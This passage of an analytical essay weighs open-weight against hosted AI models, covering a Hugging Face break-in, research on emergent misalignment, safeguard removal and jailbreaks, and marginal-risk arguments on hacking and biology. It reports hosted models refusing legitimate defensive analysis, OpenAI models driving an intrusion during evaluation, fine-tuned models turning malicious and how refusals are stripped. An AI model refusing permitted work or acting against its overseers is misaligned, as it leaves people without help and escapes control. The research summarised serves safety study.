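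The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier. They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. The team completed the analysis in hours. Hugging Face then closed the weakness, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

Several people drew broad conclusions from this. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that open models allowed defenders to work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American companies were becoming less competitive by restricting tasks that Chinese models readily performed. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Sacks was already arguing for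 fewer restrictions. But SC Media also quoted Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

Hugging Face itself said that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed one. The company did not report how long the refusals delayed its work or whether they made the damage worse. The case is good evidence that strict filters can block urgent defensive work, but it does not show how often this happens. Not every organisation could have done the same, since Hugging Face had the machines and skilled staff to run a large model at short notice.

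Vetted access would solve part of the problem, because a security team that already has approval faces fewer refusals. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a wider programme of this kind. But approval is of little use to a company that applies in the middle of an attack. Vetted access also doesn't provide the second benefit that Hugging Face described, because customers of a hosted service normally have to send their data to someone else. Anthropic has announced a version of its monitoring that would keep the data on the customer's systems.

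OpenAI later found that its own models had driven the intrusion during an internal evaluation. It also reported that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, which implies that those safeguards were not in force during the evaluation. Controls on customers do not restrain a model that escapes its developer's supervision before release.

### What outside researchers lose

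One drawback of controlled access for scientists is that experiments are harder to repeat. A researcher who measured how often Fable 5 refused requests on 10 June and tried again in July was testing a system with a different classifier, and could not have tested it for most of the time in between. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a set of results can contain responses from two models. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, so researchers can separate the responses. But the company has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can check earlier results. A researcher who has downloaded a model can rerun the same experiment years later.

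Researchers also cannot see inside a hosted model. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send requests will miss failures. With the weights, auditors can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Shevlane had already suggested a compromise in which a researcher sends the developer a program for examining the model, and the developer runs it and returns the results. Trusted researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to pass on anything that would help others copy the model. Either arrangement would give researchers some of the benefits of having the weights, but the developer would still have to agree to each study.

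Terms of use are another obstacle for researchers, because someone looking for jailbreaks behaves much like someone trying to misuse the model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that fear of losing an account or facing legal action discouraged independent testing. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who did such research in good faith. Since July 2026, outsiders have been able to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers. Anthropic's announcement explains where to send reports but makes no promise about how the company will treat people while they search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's stricter limits for risky accounts could also distort research, since someone who tests Astra aggressively may measure a more cautious version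 than ordinary customers use.

Government testers and a few specialist organisations have better access. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the American and British governments and several private groups attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. After the suspension, it promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and to assign staff to work with them. OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident (OpenAI (2026)). These testers can find problems that an ordinary customer would not. But most academics are not invited to do such work, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI itself chose who would examine its failure.

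### Who should decide on access

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies. He replied that publishing weights does not distribute power as widely as people assume, because each person gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how anyone else uses it. The main beneficiaries may also be those who are already powerful. Employers, for instance, can use AI to monitor staff who cannot ask to monitor them in return. He thought public control over access would be more democratic than publishing the weights. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, or that one organisation could host models from many developers and decide who may use each.

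His argument underestimates the value of the freedom. Hugging Face needed a tool that nobody could deny it, and did not need to govern how others used GLM 5.2. A public body that reviewed access applications carefully might have been no faster than a company.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a more detailed version of public control. Independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would sort systems into three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, including their weights. Users of models for research and development would have to provide more identification as the models' abilities grew. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, whose weights would stay private. The assessors would consider a system's abilities, how independently it acts, where people use it, and its purpose and safety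 record, and the strictest result would decide the tier. Auditors would have a right to structured access in the upper two tiers, so a company could no longer deny its critics access.

No institution yet has the authority and staff to run such a scheme, and Toh and Jain concede that it would not eliminate misuse. The suspension of Fable 5 also shows that public control can be as opaque as a company's. The government acted with immediate effect and gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, and the users who lost access had no say.

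## What researchers gain from open weights

Researchers who download a model can look inside it, retrain it and keep an unchanged copy without asking the developer. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Researchers can also learn a great deal by sending requests to a hosted model, so how much they gain from having the weights depends on the research question.

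### Questions that an API leaves open

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers and uses a list of 5,120 numbers for each word piece. Some model behaviours, such as whether it refuses a request, correspond to a fixed pattern of 5,120 numbers, called a direction.

Researchers measure how strongly the pattern is present in the activations *h* by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives *h·v*. They can strengthen the trait by replacing *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. If *v* has length 1, they can remove the trait by replacing *h* with *h − (h·v)v*. If the behaviour then changes, they know that the direction affects the behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it. Researchers can't do any of this through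 an API that returns only text.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the company chooses the training method and which results to return. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) needed more control for *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, which studied how bad behaviour passes from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) during distillation. In one version of the experiment, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word piece, whereas hosted services usually reveal a few of these probabilities at most. In another, the student picked up the teacher's misbehaviour even though it wrote its own answers to harmless prompts and the teacher only scored them.

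Weights also help researchers measure how safeguards fail. In a tampering test, the tester fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model to see how much work it takes to undo the safety training. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, argues that anyone assessing a model before an open release must have the weights to run these tests, because its future users will have them too. Researchers have shown some of the same weaknesses through fine-tuning APIs, so they don't always need the weights to prove that a safeguard can fail. But with the weights, a tester can try every kind of alteration, including those a provider would block.

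A downloaded model also stays the same. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on training chatbots to reply in the user's variety of a language, lists an identifying code for the exact version of every open model it used, so others can repeat its tests on the same files.

To see what each stage of training contributes, researchers need checkpoints saved during training as well as the final weights. *How2Everything* (2026) introduces a test of how well models write step-by-step instructions and applies it to checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2. The version with 7 billion weights scored 0.09 early in pre-training and 10.43 at the end of it. Its score rose to 22.29 in mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, and to 27.36 after the final training that turns a model into an assistant. In the version with 1 billion weights, that final stage lowered the score slightly, from 6.39 to 5.96.

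### Models and tools built for study

EleutherAI's Pythia suite (2023), with its many checkpoints, was an early set of models made for this sort of research. Google's Gemma Scope (2024), a similar resource for interpretability, is a collection of sparse autoencoders for the open-weight model Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and work out what each one represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Training autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing, which other researchers can avoid by using a published set.

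The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It supplies autoencoders for every layer, along with transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer computes and so help researchers trace how one feature leads to another. The website Neuronpedia hosts a public demonstration of safety-related features in the largest chat model (Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025), and Google suggests on its *Gemma Scope* page that researchers use the tools to investigate jailbreaks and false statements. But Google DeepMind says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, which suggests that it expects less from improving them than it once did.

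Google publishes Gemma's weights but not its training data, so these tools can show what a model learned but not where it learned it. Ai2's Olmo models let researchers study both. The 2025 generation came with its full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by a member of the team. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), ranks the 32-billion-weight base model ahead of every other fully open model it tested, including the much larger Apertus 70B. In mathematics and coding, the base model scored within a few points of strong models released with only their weights.

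In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million to build a national, fully open AI ecosystem. Other groups have also kept releasing open models. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model trained for about $5,000, lists several, including OLMoE and SmolLM3. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major training stage of a model with 16 billion weights. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published its data, code and major checkpoints, so researchers can retrace the models' development from start to finish, though they must accept a use policy before downloading the models.

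### Emergent misalignment

One line of safety research shows what outsiders could do through an API and what they needed weights for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, and several other models, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that GPT-4o then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the team had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

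Researchers were able to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, but the service did not show them what caused it. The people best placed to find out worked at OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and compared its features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and added each to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

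Researchers concluded that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, some of them malicious. Training the model on bad advice makes a malicious character more likely to appear, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

Outside researchers meanwhile worked on the same question with open models. As Wang and colleagues report, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. One with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. Turner's group could also cause the misalignment with a minimal change to a single weight matrix, so researchers had far less of the model to search for the cause. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in similar models by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Removing this direction from several differently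 trained models made them behave better.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. It starts by comparing activations in a base model and in the version trained to follow instructions. If safety training works through a few directions shared by every topic, then damaging them by fine-tuning on bad code would also affect the model's answers about health or politics.

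The two explanations imply different results for a model with no safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Erosion therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakened some features, and that reactivating some of them made misaligned models aligned again.

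Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested the persona idea on Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the model on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four unrelated topics, he summarised the differences as a set of four directions. The sets for different topics overlapped by 51% on average, compared with about 0.08% (4/5,120) for random sets of four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space.

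Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The result from adding them is more convincing, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which left it nothing to generalise. These results come from one model and one preprint.

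Later work has looked for the parts of a model that are responsible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes copying the output of single attention heads from misaligned models into the original model. Of the five head positions that contributed most, three were the same in every fine-tuned version. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded before the harmful training to predict how badly a model would later answer each question. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions.

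Open weights also gave researchers control over when training stopped. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five steps. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. By their account, OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they could only slow training by setting the learning rate to 3% of its default. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment, with hardly any loss on the task.

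An outsider with only API access could have fine-tuned the models and asked the questions, but couldn't have run the experiments that read or changed activations. Even with the weights, some of this work still depended on hosted models. Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the answers, so others can repeat their study exactly only while Anthropic keeps that model available. Nadaf avoided this problem by running an open model locally as the grader.

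### How many people use open models

Downloads give the broadest measure of use. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the Hugging Face Hub between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Over the whole period, American developers received 27.5% of downloads made in a model's first year, and Chinese developers received 6.3%. Among models created in the last twelve months of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% and American developers 15.8%.

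More than half of the downloads in that last year went to models uploaded by unaffiliated users and by international or online groups. Many of these uploaders repackage models that companies have trained. The largest publisher, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. National shares based on who uploaded a file therefore understate the role of the Chinese and American companies that trained the original models.

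The count ends in August 2025, so it leaves out the newest models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observed in September that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, but he gave no usage shares. The research on emergent misalignment fits his description, since Nadaf, Askin, Zhang and Schreiber all used Alibaba's Qwen models. A good deal of Western safety research therefore now depends on what Alibaba chooses to publish.

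Download counts are a poor measure of research use, because most people who download a model want to use it rather than study it. Silva's finding that 37.6% of safety papers analyse the internals of a model is a better measure, but still imperfect. Some of those papers come from companies studying their own closed models, and the figure leaves out researchers who fine-tuned or attacked an open model without analysing its internals.

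Researchers who study training have fewer models to choose from than the totals suggest. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed training data were downloaded more than models that meet the OSI's definition of open source.

### Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Most academics work with models small enough for their hardware, usually between 1 and 32 billion weights. A company deciding how to train its best system needs to know whether findings from such models apply to it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this for emergent misalignment. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, had each version complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, so the gap between the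 two versions measures the harm from the insecure code itself. They ran the whole experiment twice with different random seeds.

| Model | Weights | Gap in first run | Gap in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
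| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

Only the two largest chat models became misaligned both times. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. That figure is based on 13 models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, and it depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion weights. Still, a research group that tested only small models on insecure code would probably have concluded that the effect was not real.

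The type of training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, even the small ones, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This fits earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who trained small models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that they became misaligned. Small models can therefore become misaligned, but less strongly and with fewer kinds of data.

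Stopping early worked less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned only about 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never avoided it without a substantial loss of the skill. Part of the reason may be that the sentence openings were about harm and safety, which is close to what the models learned from the medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that emergent misalignment "is preventable" therefore holds better for code than for advice.

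Nadaf's results give another reason for caution about model size. When he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was framed as teaching material, 4.5% to 8.0% were. In GPT-4o, the teaching frame had largely removed the misalignment. That contrast defined the original discovery, but at Qwen2.5-14B's scale Nadaf could not detect it in the model's answers, only in the direction of the first training step.

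The mechanism has held up better than the rates. OpenAI found features for malicious characters in GPT-4o, and Nadaf used a different method to find a comparable structure in a much smaller model from another company. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, but their independent agreement is consistent with small models being useful stand-ins for larger ones.

A negative result on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one, and an exact rate measured on the small model is unlikely to hold for the large one. Open models can also be large, which is a better reply to the objection about size. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and showed a larger effect than GPT-4o. The obstacle with such a model is the cost of the hardware, which publishing the weights does not reduce. None of these experiments used a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and the version of GPT-4o that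 Schreiber and Goldstein tested dates from August 2024.

### Research inside the companies

The companies can study their own models without publishing weights, and they have better material. Wang and colleagues could use GPT-4o's pre-training data, a version without safety training and a reasoning model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. They found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the usual test of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. About 120 examples of good code were enough to reverse nearly all the damage. OpenAI can apply findings like these to its own training immediately. The paper passed peer review and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

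In-house work of this quality weakens the claim that safety research depends on open models. But outsiders discovered the problem that OpenAI later explained, and the company decided what to investigate and publish. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot check the result by looking for the toxic persona in GPT-4o. They looked for something similar in open models instead, and their findings supported the persona explanation.

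Open models also let researchers vary things that a company has little reason to vary. Askin and colleagues built 12 small datasets of bad answers, crossing three topics with four kinds of task, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on a different topic (from medical advice to financial advice, for example) than to a different kind of task on the same topic. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test in an artificial language with a small model trained from scratch, which let them control exactly how similar the tasks and topics were. A safety team could use this result to decide which questions to test after a narrow fine-tuning job.

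### When safety research makes models stronger

Published research can also help people build more capable models or misuse existing ones. Full openness about training is more likely than interpretability research to help people build more capable models. In March 2026, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, which combines two types of layer and matched Olmo 3 on a common test of general knowledge after training on 49% less text (Ai2, 2026). Any company can copy the design, including those that keep their own models closed. For someone who worries mainly about the pace of progress, this is a drawback of treating models as open research instruments. Outsiders can't tell how large the drawback is, because they can't see whether the leading laboratories had already found similar efficiency gains.

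The second risk is smaller than it looks for emergent misalignment. Nadaf's directions can turn a well-behaved model malicious, but anyone with the weights can already do that by fine-tuning on bad data. The published findings are more useful to an attacker who has only an API. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could corrupt a hosted model by submitting training data that is wrong but looks innocent enough to pass the provider's filters. That warning concerns closed models and came from a company that keeps its best models closed, so withholding weights would not have prevented its publication. Providers needed the same information to know to check for subtly wrong advice as well as openly harmful text.

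## The argument over marginal risk, premise by premise

Open weights are valuable to researchers, but that doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model, because the same files may help someone do harm. People who argue about this often differ over whether to assess what the model can do or what its release would change. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around the second question. It assesses marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose.

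For a single kind of harm, marginal risk is the chance of harm with the release minus the chance without it, given what people can already get:

marginal risk = P(harm with release) − P(harm without release)

If criminals had a 20% chance of breaking into a hospital's network this year, and a new open model would raise that to 21%, the model's marginal risk would be one percentage point, even if every criminal who succeeded used it. The formula leaves out how bad the harm would be, and one more percentage point matters far more for a pandemic than for a break-in.

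### How to look for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis of marginal risk into six steps. Analysts name the threat and the likely attackers, estimate the risk that exists without open models, and list the defences already in place. They then look for evidence that open models add risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor's team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had made society less safe, though the gaps did not make those studies wrong.

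One of the two cases the team examined was fake sexual images of real people, where it found considerable marginal risk. Older tools such as Photoshop took skill, but someone could now fine-tune an open image generator to depict a specific person and pass the tuned model to people with no skill. Many of these generators run on a laptop, and images made with them had already harmed real people, so a model can add a lot of risk even when it is far from the frontier.

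In the other case, the automated search for software flaws, the team judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models. This judgement depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance. Both assumptions need rechecking because models have become much better at hacking since 2024.

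Progress on measurement has been slow. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models.

### The cautious argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made a detailed case against releasing the most capable models. They accepted that open-source development had mostly benefited society, and thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They expected some later models to reach it, and concluded that developers should not publish those, at least initially. The cautious argument has five premises:

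1. The model has a dangerous ability.
2. Users can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. Attackers cannot already get the ability elsewhere.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from the release as attackers do.

If all five premises are true, the release makes serious harm more likely. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh this risk against the benefits of publishing, and the developer must still do that. The framework also covers only harms that someone has thought of.

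### Does the model have a dangerous ability?

For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

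The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of those without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The chatbot group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis it had not planned, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would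 mean that chatbots hindered people.

These results count against the claim that chatbots of that generation could enable novices to make viruses, but they are weak evidence that the chatbots were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An increase of 2.6 times would also worry anyone responsible for preventing an attack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and their users are both improving. The chatbots in the trial were more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

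All the chatbots in the trial were closed, but it is still relevant to open weights because participants used them without the usual safety classifiers. The trial also exposed a problem with relying on written tests as evidence. Leading models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory biology, yet novices who used the models gained little in a real laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

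The evidence on hacking is stronger, because researchers can test the whole activity on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used after its break-in. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, at every level of difficulty. AISI also ran it in a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of an expert's time. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the previous November, but did not finish the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-protected real company would be harder to attack.

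Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai itself held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws dangerous.

### Can users remove the safeguards?

GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability, so the models differed more in what they refused than in what they could do.

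The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, was somewhat less critical. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop working attacks but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. The model also appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. CAISI added that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

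Stronger safeguards have not lasted long on other open models either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, but none has yet proved reliable.

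Defenders of open release reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attackers can already get around a hosted model's safeguards, publishing its weights adds less risk. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

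This objection weakens the premise without refuting it, since the company behind a hosted model can still block the jailbreak and ban abusers. Open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that also made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. An attacker could have done the same, but because researchers did it first, the companies learned about a weakness they could work on.

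### Can anyone undo a release?

Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent. Seger and colleagues add that attackers have good reason to keep a flawed version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

An assessment made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives DeepSeek R1 as an example. If a model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. The framework recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment. Developers can use the new assessment to warn defenders, but they cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

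The permanence of an open release is a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, since a developer can publish a withheld model next year but cannot take back one it has already published. Waiting also means that researchers and companies lose the use of the model in the meantime. They also value that permanence, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 made clear.

### Can attackers already get the ability elsewhere?

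The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, a gap known as the open-weight lag. The research organisation Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI and CAISI estimate it by finding which earlier closed model an open model matches.

| Source | What it compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months on average |
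| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months behind GPT-5.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months behind Claude Opus 4.6 |

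The lag narrowed on AISI's hacking tests but grew slightly on Epoch's general index. AISI warns that its figures cover only hacking and do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its tests to get the most out of them.

A short lag between open models and the frontier can support either side. A supporter of release can say that the open model offers nothing new, because better closed models already exist. A critic can answer that closed models are monitored, and that the release makes the ability available without monitoring. An analyst measuring what a release adds for an attacker should therefore compare the model with the best one the attacker can already use without controls. That is often the previous open model, though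 it could be a closed one with a known jailbreak.

Price also affects what attackers can get. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse in the simulated network, but an attacker with little money could run it many times.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in 2025. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. They call this approach sensible but say that it relies on a baseline that keeps changing, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's step-by-step comparisons of GPT-2. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

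One developer's restraint also achieves less when others soon publish an equivalent, as happened with GPT-2.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Seger and colleagues, like Shevlane and Dafoe before them, doubt that the comparison with open-source software holds for AI. They add that finding a flaw in a highly capable model takes a lot of time and money, and that fixing it is often difficult. Kapoor and colleagues are more optimistic, because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and can use AI to monitor those systems for signs of intrusion.

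Delangue of Hugging Face argues that the systems that stopped one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Most hospitals also lack a security team like the one at Hugging Face.

AISI thinks the lag between closed and open-weight models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic sought to give them the same head start with Project Glasswing. A few months may be enough for some defences but not for others.

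Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, defenders learn of it the same day, and an open model with the same ability follows six months later.

| | Repairing a software flaw | Vaccinating against an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 2 months | 3 years |
| Position when the open model arrives | Ready for 4 months | Another 2 years and 6 months to go |
| Position if the open model arrives after only 1 month | 1 month late | 2 years and 11 months late |

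A few months' delay in releasing a model can decide whether a software defence is ready in time, but it hardly matters for the virus. For a delay to help against the virus, developers would have to hold back such models for three years, or defenders would need something faster than a vaccine.

The example makes software defence look easier than it is. A repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and capable models may find new flaws faster than people can deal with the old ones. The example also understates what can be done in biology, where some defences work before an outbreak. For instance, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker from getting the material.

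Cyber and biology may call for different release policies. Models have clearly become capable hackers, but defenders can sometimes respond within weeks. It is much less certain that models can help a novice make a dangerous virus, but if they can, the defence would be slow and the harm could be enormous. Someone could reasonably support publishing a strong hacking model once defenders have had a head start, and oppose publishing any model that gave substantial help with making a pandemic virus.

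### The letter of July 2026

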